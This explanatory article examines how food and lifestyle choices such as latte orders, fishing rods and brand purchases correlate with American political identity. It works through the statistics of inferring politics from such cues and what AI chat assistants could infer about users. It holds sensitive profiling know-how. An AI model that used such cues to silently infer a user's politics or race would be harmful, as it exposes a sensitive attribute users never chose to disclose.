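# Food and lifestyle choices as clues to political identity, and what they let AI systems infer about users

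## One food choice as evidence of political identity

What people eat, drink, buy and do in their spare time varies with their politics. In *Coming apart?* (2020), the economists Bertrand and Kamenica found that conservatives in the United States are more likely to own a fishing rod and to eat at Arby's, a roast-beef chain, while liberals are more likely to buy at Starbucks. Such a habit is a *lifestyle marker*, which has no explicit political content but is more common on one political side than on the other. Anyone who notices it can use it as a *proxy*, an observable trait that stands in for an unobserved one, to guess a person's *political identity*, meaning their party, ideology or vote.

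People often guess one another's politics from food and lifestyle choices. Software can do the same, and a chat assistant that helps with recipes, presents and holiday plans receives plenty of material for such guesses from users who may never bring up politics. The reliability of a guess is partly a matter of arithmetic. The latte, a fixture of American political folklore, is a good example because two researchers counted who orders one.

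### Who orders the latte

In 1997 the journalist David Brooks wrote in *The Weekly Standard* about "latte towns", home to well-off, left-of-center people who had given up activism for comfort. The phrase "latte liberal" then spread, and an attack ad against the Democrat Howard Dean mentioned lattes and Volvos. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, the sociologists DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) argued that social networks can amplify very small affinities between lifestyle and ideology into stereotypes like this one, but they could not check whether liberals drink more lattes. The stereotype is a *perceived association*, a belief about how strongly a taste and a political side go together. The *actual association* is how strongly they do go together, which nobody had measured for lattes.

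In *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz and Jahnavi Rao, a recent high-school graduate, used a nationally representative survey of more than 1,500 Americans that the polling firm GfK ran in 2014. GfK first asked how many days a week people drank coffee. The 72% who drank it at least weekly then said what kind they would order if they were in a coffee shop in the morning. Mutz and Rao asked about a hypothetical order rather than a purchase so that people with no coffee shop nearby could still state a preference. Respondents also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal.

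Among the 1,053 coffee drinkers in the comparison, 16% of liberals preferred a latte, against about 11% of moderates and 9% of conservatives. Plain brewed coffee was the most popular choice by a wide margin in all three groups, though its lead was smaller among liberals. Liberals and conservatives did not differ in whether they liked coffee, or in their preference for any other specialty coffee.

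The stereotype is true in the sense that the gap exists, but the gap is small and the survey measures it imprecisely. If the three groups were about equally large, the seven-point gap between liberals and conservatives would have a margin of error of about five points.

Mutz and Rao then tested four explanations for the gap. Liberals may live nearer to coffee shops, or they may have more money for expensive coffee. Gender may explain it, since women are both more liberal than men and fonder of lattes. Finally, conservatives, who are on average more nationalistic, may avoid a drink with a foreign name.

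The test used probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's traits into a probability, here the probability of preferring a latte. With liberalness as the only trait, each step along the ideology scale had a weight of 0.08. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, that implies about a 7.5% chance of preferring a latte for the most conservative respondents and 17% for the most liberal. Mutz and Rao added the explanations one at a time to see whether the 0.08 shrank, because adding them all at once would have hidden which one was responsible.

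- For coffee shops, they counted the Starbucks branches in each respondent's ZIP code. The count ran from none, for 39% of Americans, to 16. People with more branches nearby did prefer lattes more often, but the weight on liberalness stayed at 0.08.
- Income, in 19 brackets, also predicted lattes, and also left the 0.08 where it was.
- Women preferred lattes more than men did. The 0.08 did not move.
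- For nationalism, respondents rated their agreement with three statements, one of them that American culture is superior to others. With this index in the model the weight on liberalness fell to 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

When the model included all four, each still predicted latte drinking, but ideology did not. Mutz and Rao concluded that conservatives pass over lattes because the word sounds foreign. They cited a precedent from 2003, when the United States and France disagreed over the Iraq war and sales of products with French-sounding names fell in American supermarkets, even for products made in America.

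The conclusion is plausible, but the drop from 0.08 to 0.01 is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The nationalism model includes 896 people, while the others include 1,059. Mutz and Rao do not report the simple model for the smaller group, so some of the drop could come from the change in sample. Agreeing that one's own culture is superior is also close to part of what many Americans mean by "conservative", so controlling for it may remove some of the effect of ideology itself, along with any rival cause. An experiment that offered the same drink under an English name would be a more direct test.

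Someone who only wants to guess a person's politics can use the gap whatever its cause. The cause does matter for how much the cue adds to other information. Whether a user drinks lattes is just as informative about ideology when a system already knows the user's sex, income and neighbourhood.

### From a gap to a guess

Imagine a room with 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, all coffee drinkers, who order the way Mutz and Rao's respondents did.

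| Order | Liberals | Conservatives | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latte | 16 | 9 | liberal | 16 |
| Anything else | 84 | 91 | conservative | 91 |

The *likelihood ratio* of a cue is how many times more common the cue is in one group than in the other. For the latte it is 16/9, or about 1.8. Of the 25 people holding a latte, 16 are liberals, so a latte drinker in this room has a 64% chance of being liberal.

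Ordering a latte is a fairly good clue that someone is liberal, but 175 of the 200 people ordered something else. The cue is nearly useless for them, since it only lowers their chance of being liberal from 50% to 48%. The best way to guess everyone's side from this cue is to guess "liberal" for the latte drinkers and "conservative" for everyone else. This gets 107 of the 200 right, or 53.5%, while flipping a coin would get about 100 right.

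The 53.5% is a *balanced accuracy*, the share of guesses that would be correct if the two groups were equally large, so chance is 50%. Plain accuracy can mislead when the groups differ in size. In a town where 80% of people are conservative, someone who always guesses "conservative" is right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals, but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

A group's *base rate* is how common it is before anyone sees a cue, and it affects the conclusion a cue supports in a particular case. Multiplying the odds before the cue by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. If the odds start even, a latte makes them 1.8 to 1 that the drinker is liberal, which is the 64% above. Where liberals outnumber conservatives three to one, the odds become 5.3 to 1, or a probability of 84%. Where conservatives outnumber liberals three to one, the probability is 37%,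 so "conservative" is still the better guess.

Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that 35% of American adults called themselves conservative in 2025, 33% moderate and 28% liberal. The 64% figure was for a room without moderates. As a rough illustration that includes them, combining Gallup's base rates with the 2014 latte shares makes about 40% of latte drinkers liberal, 32% moderate and 28% conservative. "Liberal" is then the best single guess about a stranger with a latte, but it is wrong more often than right.

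Several cues can be combined. Suppose two cues each favor liberal with a likelihood ratio of 16/9, and within each political group, having one doesn't make a person more likely to have the other. The ratios then multiply to about 3.2, so if liberal and conservative were equally likely beforehand, a person who shows both cues is liberal with probability 76%. Real tastes are rarely this independent. If nationalism keeps someone away from lattes, it probably keeps them away from other foreign-sounding products too, so the second cue partly repeats the first and the multiplied figure is too high. Many weak cues can still be much more informative together than one alone. Bertrand and Kamenica guessed ideology correctly a little over 70% of the time from thousands of answers about products and brands.

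### The ceiling on any guess

The 53.5% is also the most that anyone could get from this cue. Bertrand and Kamenica give the general formula for two groups of equal size:

best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × total variation distance

The *total variation distance* measures how differently two groups behave. It is half the sum of the gaps between the two groups' shares for every possible observation. For the latte, the groups differ by 7 points on "latte" and by 7 points on "anything else", so the distance is half of 14 points, or 0.07. Adding half of that distance to one half gives 0.535, the best accuracy a guesser can achieve here. The distance runs from 0, where the groups behave identically and nobody can beat a coin toss, to 1, where they have no behaviour in common and a guesser can be right every time.

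The best guess is always the group in which the observation is more common. If the two groups are the same size, and an observation has share p in one and q in the other, it adds half of the larger share to the overall success rate. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Summed over all observations, the averages come to 1 and the half-gaps come to the total variation distance, so the success rate is half of (1 + distance).

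The formula can also be expressed as an error rate. When the two groups are equal in size, the lowest possible error is half the overlap between them (*Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, 2025). For lattes, the overlap between liberals and conservatives is 93%, so the lowest possible error is 46.5%. A derivation in *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) extends the result to samples of unequal size, provided the score is balanced accuracy.

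No algorithm can therefore predict political identity with more than 53.5% accuracy from latte preference alone. A better system can collect more information about the person or record it in finer detail. A full coffee order is at least as informative as "latte or not", because grouping drinks together can hide political differences between the people who prefer them but cannot create those differences.

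The formula can also convert a reported accuracy into a gap between groups. In 2009, Bertrand and Kamenica could guess ideology with 54.6% accuracy knowing only whether someone bought at Starbucks, and with 53.8% accuracy knowing only whether they bought at Arby's. Liberals and conservatives therefore differed by about nine points in whether they bought at Starbucks and about eight points for Arby's, similar to the seven-point gap for lattes.

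### Other scores, and what they are scores against

Many researchers report the *AUC* instead of balanced accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Chance is 0.5 here as well, but an AUC of 0.75 does not generally mean that the model is right 75% of the time. If the model's scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 68%, and an AUC of 0.85 to about 77%. The two measures are equal for a single yes-or-no cue such as the latte, which has an AUC of 0.535 when ties are counted as half.

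The *F1 score*, common in research on text, is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the flagged cases are right, and how many of the true cases the method finds. It stays low if either share is low. In the room of 200, using lattes to detect liberals flags 25 people and is right about 64% of them, but it finds only 16 of the 100 liberals, so its F1 is 0.26. Labeling the other 175 people conservative gives an F1 of 0.66 for detecting conservatives. The average of the two scores, called the macro F1, is 0.46.

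Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that random guessing between two equal groups has an expected macro F1 of 0.5. A rule that rarely guesses "liberal" can be right more often than random guessing and still have a lower macro F1. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which measure each one used.

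A score also depends on the *label*, the record of a person's real politics that researchers check a guess against. Mutz and Rao used each respondent's own placement on the ideology scale. For users of the debating site Debate.org, Lee and colleagues used the party each user had stated. Reddit users don't state a party, so they were labeled by their record of well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum. Five human readers then judged the Reddit users from samples of their comments, and the majority verdict matched the label 92% of the time. That is good agreement, but if some labels are wrong, even a guesser who is always right about people's politics will score below 100%.

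### Party, ideology and vote

Political labels differ in what they measure as well as in quality. *Ideology* is where people place themselves between liberal and conservative. *Party* is the organisation they identify with. *Vote* is the choice they made in a particular election, if they voted. Because the ballot is secret, researchers usually have to rely on what people report.

Party and ideology overlap less than American political talk suggests. In Gallup's 2025 figures, 27% of adults identified as Democrats, 27% as Republicans and 45% as independents. When pressed, most independents leaned toward a party, with 20% of all adults leaning Democratic and 15% Republican, while 10% leaned toward neither. Among Republicans, 77% were conservative. Democrats were more mixed, with 59% liberal, 32% moderate and 8% conservative.

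A preference for lattes can be a weaker clue to party than to ideology. Suppose the preference depends only on ideology, at the 2014 rates, and the parties have the ideological makeup Gallup found in 2025. About 14% of Democrats would then prefer lattes, compared with between 9% and 10% of Republicans. The likelihood ratio would fall from 1.8 for ideology to about 1.4 for party, and the best balanced accuracy would fall from 53.5% to about 52%. Applying the ideology figure to party would therefore overestimate an already small effect.

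### Politics in everyday talk

Political identity is a *sensitive attribute*, a personal fact that can harm someone if exposed, like religion, race, health or sexual orientation. Campaigns can use it to send tailored messages to chosen groups of voters. This practice became notorious in 2018 through the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested Facebook profiles for political work. An employer or a government could use this information in worse ways. People can choose not to state their party, but few think of a coffee order as revealing their politics.

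Until recently, guessing people's politics at scale took expertise and data. Researchers collected *digital traces*, the likes, visits, posts and other data that online activity leaves behind, and labels for thousands of people, then trained a model on them. A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, has learned many links between culture and politics from the large amounts of text it was trained on, so it can attempt the guess *zero-shot*, meaning from instructions alone, without examples labelled for the task. Lee and colleagues argue that anyone who can write a simple prompt can now profile people.

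OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had grown to more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

Users reveal both their tastes and their opinions to an AI assistant. A *lifestyle cue* is a taste or habit alone, such as a request for a latte recipe. An *opinion cue* is a view voiced while discussing a non-political subject, such as a complaint in the same request that Americans should stop giving their food foreign names.

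The difference between opinions and lifestyle cues matters a good deal for accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o guess the party of Debate.org users, it did nearly as well from arguments about religion (an F1 of 0.74) as from arguments about politics (0.75), and clearly worse from posts about sports, music, fashion or films. Similarly, in the latte survey, once Mutz and Rao had respondents' opinions on three statements about America, the respondents' choice of drink added almost no information about their ideology.

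## Why tastes and politics go together

Researchers have offered five explanations for the link between taste and politics: shared values, class, demographics, social networks and deliberate signalling. The nationalism that may lie behind the latte gap is an example of shared values. Several explanations can be true at once, but they have different consequences for a system guessing someone's politics. If a taste only reflects age, race and schooling, it won't improve the guesses of a system that already has that information. If the taste spread because friends copied friends, it may go with the opposite politics in another country.

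### Class and cultural capital

The oldest account comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose book *Distinction* (1979) drew on surveys of French taste in the 1960s. He argued that families hand down both economic capital (money and property) and cultural capital (education, manners and ease with whatever a society counts as refined). A child's upbringing makes some food, music and furniture feel natural and other kinds feel vulgar, so taste marks class even in people who aren't trying to show it.

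In Bourdieu's France, people's politics were linked to their mix of cultural and economic capital. Teachers, who had more cultural than economic capital, tended to the left, and business owners, who had more economic than cultural capital, tended to the right. A taste and a vote can therefore go together because both come from the same social position.

One objection is that high-status people don't keep to high culture. In 1992 the sociologist Richard Peterson called them cultural omnivores, and the reference publisher EBSCO describes his typical omnivore as a young, highly educated and affluent professional. If such people also listen to country music, a taste for country reveals little about class. Defenders of Bourdieu reply that status now shows in how people consume. *Market Work and the Formation of the Omnivorous Consumer Subject* (Pomiès and Arsel, 2022) found this among coffee drinkers.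 They grew up drinking ordinary coffee for the energy and the company, but later, under the influence of people who sell and promote fine coffee, they learned to appreciate its formal qualities, much as one learns to look at a painting. A record showing only that someone drinks coffee would not capture this difference.

Cultural omnivores, people with broad tastes in music and art, also differ politically from other people, at least in Britain. *Understanding cultural omnivores* (2019), which uses two long-running British household surveys, finds that they are more trusting, more willing to take risks, more favorable to the European Union and more engaged in politics. Knowing a single item that someone likes isn't enough to tell how broad their tastes are.

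### Demographic sorting

A simpler explanation is that tastes and politics both vary with demographics. Older people, rural people and Black Americans each have some distinctive habits and voting patterns, so a habit can be more common on the left or right without any connection to ideology itself.

DellaPosta, Shi and Macy studied the link between tastes and politics using the General Social Survey, a national survey that the University of Chicago has run since 1972. Liberals in the survey preferred blues, reggae, jazz and new age music and were more likely to read horoscopes, while conservatives preferred gospel and country. *Why do liberals drink lattes?* examined 22,572 correlations between pairs of answers from 1972 to 2010 and found that 14,436 were statistically significant. In large samples, even weak correlations can be significant. With 1,500 respondents, a correlation of about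 0.05 is enough, and using one evenly split yes-or-no trait to predict another at that correlation gives a balanced accuracy of 52.5%.

When DellaPosta and colleagues added demographic traits to their statistical models, most of the ideological differences in lifestyle remained. They also argued that demographic explanations need a separate story for each of thousands of correlations, and that even a good story assumes some tastes, such as farmers liking country music, without explaining them.

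The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (Ruch, Zhang and Macy, 2022), which used audience counts that Facebook offered to advertisers in 2017. For each of 14,579 interests, the data included how many American followers Facebook classed as liberal or conservative, and how these divided by race, education, age, gender and income. The researchers scored each interest from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). The most conservative interests were openly political, such as "Stop Illegal Immigration" and the radio host Rush Limbaugh. The five most liberal were all Black entertainers, among them the singer Jazmine Sullivan at −0.977.

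Sullivan's fans score as liberal largely because many of them are Black and, by Facebook's count, most Black Americans lean liberal. To remove this effect, Ruch and colleagues measured how much more conservative an interest's followers in each racial group were than that group's average member. They then averaged these differences, weighting each group by its share of the followers. After this adjustment, Black entertainers were no longer among the most liberal interests, and an electric concept car, Planned Parenthood and the comedian John Oliver replaced them.

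Ruch and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their conclusion that demographics account for at least 27.36% of the political lean in Facebook interests. The figure matches their Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for the race adjustment, 0.2736, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after the adjustment and doesn't measure how much lean disappeared. The two sets of scores are also on different scales. The published formula for the raw score multiplies by two and the formula for the adjusted score doesn't, so an interest with no demographic confounding would seem to lose half its lean. Planned Parenthood's score went from about −0.95 to −0.44, but on the same scale the second score is −0.88. If the scores follow a bell curve, halving all of them would by itself produce a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of roughly 0.19, about what Ruch and colleagues report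 for gender (0.18) and income (0.17).

Halving every score would leave the ranking of interests unchanged, so the reordering would still hold. Ruch and colleagues ran a check on the 1993 General Social Survey that gives a better idea of the size of the reduction. When they added race to the model, the weight of ideology in predicting a liking for rap fell by about a fifth, from 0.086 to 0.069. They adjusted for only one trait at a time and did not adjust for place, so adjusting for several traits together could reduce the weight further.

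A system that labels a user liberal for liking Jazmine Sullivan is, in effect, inferring the user's race and then applying that group's average politics. It has therefore inferred two sensitive attributes, race and political identity.

### Shared values and personality

Psychologists look for a trait that produces both the politics and the taste. In *Political Ideology and Cultural Consumption*, Buechner, Clarkson and colleagues (2022) found across four studies that liberals prefer global cultural experiences, and they tied this to psychological flexibility. In *Liberals as Cultural Omnivores*, Rogers and Jost (2022) used the 2016 National Consumer Survey of more than 20,000 Americans to count how many films, television shows, live performances, magazines, websites, hobbies, beer brands and kinds of music each person engaged with. Liberals had higher counts, even after the researchers adjusted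 for age, income and regional population density. Openness to new experiences explained part of the difference.

DellaPosta and colleagues had already questioned explanations of this kind, asking why liberals would also like home-grown New Age spirituality if they like lattes and Volvos for being foreign. Openness is broader than a liking for foreign things and could explain both tastes. But it is so broad that it would fit almost any taste that turned out to be liberal, so it does little to predict which tastes will. The survey also can't show whether the openness or the tastes came first, since people who try many things may come to describe themselves as open.

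Whatever its cause, the difference in breadth makes typically liberal tastes stronger clues to politics than typically conservative ones. *Politicultural Linking* (Scaduto, 2025), a review of research on inferences between politics and everyday traits, reports that conservatives keep to their distinctive tastes, while liberals also take up many conservative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of conservatives and 30% of liberals listen to country music, while 30% of liberals and 10% of conservatives listen to reggae. The likelihood ratio is 1.3 for country and 3 for reggae. If the two groups are equally large, a country listener has a 57% chance of being conservative, and a reggae listener has a 75% chance of being liberal.

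In *The Polarization of Popular Culture*, Rawlings and Childress (2024) examined attitudes to 135 well-known films, television shows, musicians, sports and leisure activities. Liberals did not dislike conservative popular culture, but conservatives disliked the culture that Black and urban liberals make and enjoy. A user's stated dislike of hip-hop may therefore be a better clue to their politics than a stated liking for country.

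The number of tastes someone has is also a clue to their politics, but it can easily mislead software. An assistant that has heard about only two of a user's tastes can't tell whether the user has few tastes or just hasn't mentioned the others.

### Friends copying friends

DellaPosta and colleagues looked for the cause outside the individual. Surveys record a respondent's age and schooling but almost never the tastes of the respondent's friends. Two familiar tendencies could be at work there. *Homophily* is the tendency to associate with people like oneself, and social influence is the tendency to grow more like one's associates. To see what the two produce together, they built a computer simulation. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba, who extended this work in *Effect of Network Homophily and Partisanship on Social Media to “Oil Spill” Polarizations* (2026), describe how it runs:

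1. Each simulated person has a political side that never changes and a set of tastes that can.
2. Everyone has a place in a fixed network of tight clusters, with few links between clusters.
3. One person picks a contact to interact with. The more alike two people are in politics and taste, the likelier the pick.
4. If their politics match but they differ on a taste, the person adopts the contact's taste.
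5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 many times with different people.

Suppose lattes start out slightly more popular among the liberals in one cluster. Liberals mostly interact with other liberals, so a liberal who doesn't drink lattes meets latte drinkers more often than a conservative does, and may start drinking them too. This makes the cluster's liberals more alike in taste as well as politics, so they interact with one another even more often and the gap in latte drinking widens.

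The Tsukuba researchers state the rule for choosing contacts as a formula, which follows a 2022 model by Törnberg. Each person has ten tastes, and *a* is the strength of their partisanship:

similarity = (*a* × same side + number of matching tastes) / (*a* + 10)

"Same side" is 1 if the two people's politics match and 0 otherwise. The chance of picking someone is proportional to the similarity raised to the power *a*. If one contact shares a person's politics and three tastes, and another has the opposite politics but shares four tastes, the two are equally likely to be picked when *a* = 1. The political ally is 3.4 times as likely to be picked when *a* = 3, and 32 times as likely when *a* = 5.

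The simulation can include a small influence from demographics and values. When DellaPosta and colleagues let people's backgrounds affect their opinions, even a very small effect grew into a large divide. On this view, demographics and networks both help explain the divide, because background determines which way each group leans and people widen the gap by copying one another.

In *A Structural Learning Model of Cultural Polarization*, Macy describes a model in which 100 people start with random positions on ten cultural traits. They copy people who resemble them and move away from those who don't. All 45 pairs of traits can end up strongly correlated, but which positions go together is arbitrary and changes from run to run.

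In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to ten separate "worlds" and asked for their views on 20 statements about unfamiliar topics, such as robot lawyers. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had so far agreed more with each statement. The gap between the parties, on a scale where 1 is complete opposition, was 0.2 to 0.3 in these worlds and about 0.1 in the two worlds without this information. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that agreed more in one world agreed less in another. The party gap among the first ten people to answer predicted the later gap well (a correlation of 0.67), whereas the gap in the worlds without this information predicted it poorly (0.18).

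Macy and colleagues chose statements of opinion with little partisan history, so their result applies most directly to new controversies. The design also gave early participants extra influence. As *The marginal majority effect* points out, participants saw which party agreed more but not by how much, so a tiny lead looked the same as a large one.

One weakness of the simulations is that their results depend heavily on how people find contacts. The Tsukuba researchers measured the gap between the fraction of ten tastes shared by two people with the same politics and the fraction shared by two people with opposite politics. When contacts changed at random, moderates showed no gap and extreme partisans showed a gap of about 0.8. When people dropped contacts who were too unlike them, the gap was 0.80 for moderates and only 0.14 for extreme partisans. Under this second rule, stronger partisans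 need more in common with their contacts. Someone with *a* = 2 keeps a political ally who shares a single taste, but someone with *a* = 6 requires four shared tastes out of ten, which few allies have at the start. Extreme partisans therefore break up into small cliques, each with its own tastes. Both rules are plausible descriptions of social media, so the simulations can show that copying could align taste with politics, but not that it did, or for whom.

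Real social circles may also be less uniform than these models suggest. Baldassarri and Bearman (2007) noted that people experience agreement in their personal networks even though those networks contain much disagreement. Their model of influence produces both at once, so mixed networks don't rule out the mechanism.

### Signals and politicised brands

People also adopt or avoid a taste because of what others will conclude from it. Scaduto points out that people may hide or give up a habit with a political reputation for fear of being misread. The habit then becomes more common on one side, which strengthens the reputation. Politicians have to watch closely what their tastes suggest. At the 2024 Republican convention, the crowd booed when Usha Vance mentioned that her husband, the vice-presidential candidate JD Vance, likes to cook Indian and vegetarian food.

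Where people dislike the other party, a small shift in tastes may be enough to divide the parties. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models a population that splits evenly on some choice, regardless of party. That even split is unstable, so if a few members of one party switch, the two parties can end up on opposite sides.

Public figures can also acquire a partisan meaning. Elder, Gulati and colleagues (2026), political scientists and a sociologist writing about Taylor Swift, warned that common ground shrinks when pop stars become partisan litmus tests. Praise for such a star is closer to an opinion cue than to a lifestyle marker.

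Signalling depends on other people seeing the choice, so it explains preferences in cars and hats better than preferences in breakfast cereal. Companies can also avoid taking a political side. Oyserman and Schwarz (2017), in *Conservatism as a situated identity*, discuss advertisements in which the actor Matthew McConaughey, in a light Texan accent, talks to his dogs and makes way for a bull on the road. They argue that liberals and conservatives each notice the cues that fit their own identity and overlook the rest, so one advertisement can appeal to both, and choosing a brand that appeals equally to both is no clue to a person's politics.

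### What each explanation implies for a guesser

The table gives the consequences of each explanation if it were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Does taste add to known demographics? | Does the cue work in another country? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Somewhat, since income and schooling measure cultural capital only roughly | Breadth of taste may; particular items often won't | Until the item becomes common in every class |
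| Demographics | No | Only where the same groups have the same tastes and politics | As long as the groups keep both |
| Values | Yes | Yes, if the same values divide the parties there | Longer than most, since values change slowly |
| Networks | Yes, since taste reflects unseen friends | Not reliably, since the direction may be reversed | Yes, until something restarts the copying |
| Signalling | Yes, a good deal | Only if the quarrel is international | As long as the quarrel does |

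Evidence from the General Social Survey suggests that demographics alone don't explain the link between tastes and politics, but their role may differ between liberals and conservatives. Rawlings and Childress found that liberals' tastes are more rooted in their demographics, while conservatives' tastes seem to come more directly from their ideology. A system that already knows a user's age, race and education may therefore learn more about their politics from a conservative taste than from a liberal one. If the system knows nothing else about the user, the liberal taste can be the stronger clue, as in the reggae example.

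Most research on political inference is about the United States, as Scaduto notes, so there is much less evidence on other countries. The findings on British omnivores suggest that breadth of taste can be linked to politics elsewhere too. Individual items look like less dependable clues, even within one country, because the audience of a British television show can shift from one political side to the other.

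### Is politics spreading into more of life?

If copying and signalling reinforce themselves, more and more tastes should become associated with one political side over time. In *Pluralistic Collapse*, DellaPosta (2020) suggested that polarization might spread like an oil spill, reaching opinions that used to have nothing to do with politics. Most researchers had instead looked for polarization by checking whether disagreements over issues such as abortion and taxes had become more tightly linked.

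To test the idea, DellaPosta turned 219 opinion questions from the General Social Survey into a network for each survey year from 1972 to 2016. Two opinions have a stronger link the more strongly they correlate, whether positively or negatively. An algorithm sorted the opinions into clusters by taking random walks along the links, because these walks tend to stay among strongly linked opinions. The two largest clusters contained 30% and 24% of the opinions in 1972, and 37% and 32% in 2016. The opinions they absorbed included whether astrology is scientific, whether most people can be trusted and whether older people should share a home with their grown children.

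DellaPosta described the trends as modest. Across 5,000 resamplings of the survey respondents, the growth of the two largest clusters was just short of statistical significance, though the tendency of opinions to form distinct clusters rose reliably, by about 12%. The survey doesn't ask every question every year, so many of the links in the network are model estimates. The data cover only opinions, so they can't show whether politics has spread to what people eat and buy.

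The best long-run evidence on those habits comes from Bertrand and Kamenica, who tracked how liberals and conservatives differed in television, food, use of time and other habits. The distance between groups stayed largely the same, as they explain in Chicago Booth's *Is America's Cultural Divide Growing?* The most striking exception, Chicago Booth reports, was social attitudes, where liberals and conservatives had moved further apart than at any time in 40 years. The two results fit together if politics has come to shape more of people's opinions but has barely changed what they buy.

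Rawlings and Childress measured how far political divisions extend into popular culture and found that many items lean toward one political side, but most only weakly. The British newspaper City AM, describing American research on these divisions, reports that items without a political lean tend to be either bland and very widely known, such as the band Coldplay, or niche interests, such as rowing.

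The most recent test is an August 2026 conference paper, *The "Oil Spill" as Dimensionality Reduction?*, which follows 1.5 million Twitter users matched to their voter registrations from 2011 to 2022. It groups what they shared into 30 "lifestyle bundles" and examines whether these are collapsing into a single partisan divide. The preliminary finding is that this is happening only unevenly. Republican groups concentrate on particular bundles while Democratic consumption stays spread out, as the work on omnivores would predict, and demographic divisions limit the consolidation on both sides.

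Rawlings and Childress found that politically divided tastes form several loosely connected clusters instead of one. Cues from different clusters should overlap less than cues from the same one, so someone guessing a person's politics can learn more from a singer and a sport the person likes than from two country singers.

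## What shopping surveys and purchase records reveal

In a 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2023, Bertrand and Kamenica measured how much a person's habits reveal when thousands of them are considered together. They defined the *cultural distance* between two groups as the share of people whose group a computer program can guess correctly from their habits.

### Thousands of answers about shopping

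The data on purchases came from GfK, the firm that ran the latte survey. From 1992 to 2016, its annual survey covered between 15,352 and 22,033 Americans. Interviewers asked about each person's circumstances and left a long questionnaire for the household's main shopper, with questions such as whether the household had used Grey Poupon mustard in the last six months. Bertrand and Kamenica turned the answers into between 7,241 and 9,368 yes-or-no items, depending on the year. Respondents also placed themselves on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, which served as the label in the tests of political identity.

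The tests of ideology cover 1994 to 2009, because the number of people with no recorded ideology changed sharply after that. Each test had five steps:

1. The researchers drew equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, 4,864 people in all, and left out everyone who had chosen "middle of the road".
2. They set aside a random 30%, about 1,460 people, as a *hold-out sample*.
3. They trained three programs on the other 3,400 or so. An elastic net adds up weighted answers and drops those that don't help, a regression tree splits people by one question after another, and a random forest averages many such trees.
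4. They combined the three predictions, using weights that fitted the training cases best.
5. They guessed the side of each person in the hold-out sample and counted the correct guesses.

The hold-out sample is essential because the survey had at least twice as many items as people in the training data. With that many items, a program can find a combination that sorts those people perfectly by luck, so only its score on new people is informative.

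| Guess | Evidence | People per test | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative | purchases | 4,864 | low 70s, with no trend from 1994 to 2009 |
| Top or bottom quarter of income | purchases | 5,810 | 85% to 89%, with no trend |
| White or non-white | purchases | 4,150 | about 79% in 1992, 87% in 2016 |
| Man or woman | purchases | 15,036 | almost all |
| Liberal or conservative | opinions | 552 | 68.5% in 1976, 74.2% in 1996, 81.0% in 2016 |

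Ideology was harder to guess from purchases than sex, race or income group. Some of the income result reflects what people can afford. In 2016, knowing only whether someone owned an iPhone was enough to guess their income group correctly 69.8% of the time, which is almost as accurate as guessing ideology from thousands of purchases.

The last row of the table uses 83 questions from the General Social Survey, excluding those about party and voting. One opinion could be as informative as a whole household's shopping. In 2016, knowing whether someone would allow abortion for a single woman was enough to guess their ideology correctly 71.2% of the time. But the gap in accuracy between opinions and purchases was smaller in the 1990s, and the shopping data end before the accuracy of opinions peaked.

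The 81.0% probably overstates what opinions reveal. The survey often asks only two-thirds of respondents a given question, and Bertrand and Kamenica filled in the missing answers from the distribution of answers on the respondent's own political side. A person's real opinions overlap, as tastes do. The filled-in answers are related to the person's other answers only through politics, so they give the program more independent evidence than real answers would.

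### Drinkers, anglers and bakers

Bertrand and Kamenica also measured how accurately each item alone predicts a person's politics. The table below shows the gap between the two sides in the share of people who bought, used or owned each item, calculated from that accuracy with the formula for the best possible guess.

| Year | Item | More common among | Accuracy alone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
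| 1994 | Beer | liberals | 56.1% | 12 |
| 1994 | Jell-O | conservatives | 54.9% | 10 |
| 2001 | Imported beer | liberals | 56.7% | 13 |
| 2001 | Cracker Barrel restaurants | conservatives | 53.3% | 7 |
| 2009 | Fishing rod | conservatives | 56.8% | 14 |
| 2009 | A novel | liberals | 56.7% | 13 |
| 2009 | Jimmy Dean sausage | conservatives | 53.2% | 6 |

Alcohol was the most consistent sign of a liberal in the earlier years. Alcoholic drinks made up five of the ten most telling products in 1994 and eight in 2001. By 2009 imported beer was the only one left, and fishing equipment had taken four of the ten places. Overall accuracy had barely changed, but many of the clues from 2001 were out of date.

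No meat was among the ten most telling products in any of the three years, though the brand lists include Jimmy Dean sausage and Arby's. One likely reason is that most households buy some meat, so a yes-or-no question can't distinguish people who eat it daily from those who rarely do.

The brands that best predicted ideology were mostly food brands, including all of the top ten in 2001 and seven of the top ten in 2009. Many of those associated with conservatives were for home baking, such as Crisco shortening, Gold Medal flour and Nestlé baking chips. Bertrand and Kamenica did not adjust for age or family life, which these purchases may reflect as much as ideology. Buying from Starbucks may similarly reflect education. It identified people with some college education 55.1% of the time in 2005, slightly better than it identified liberals in 2009.

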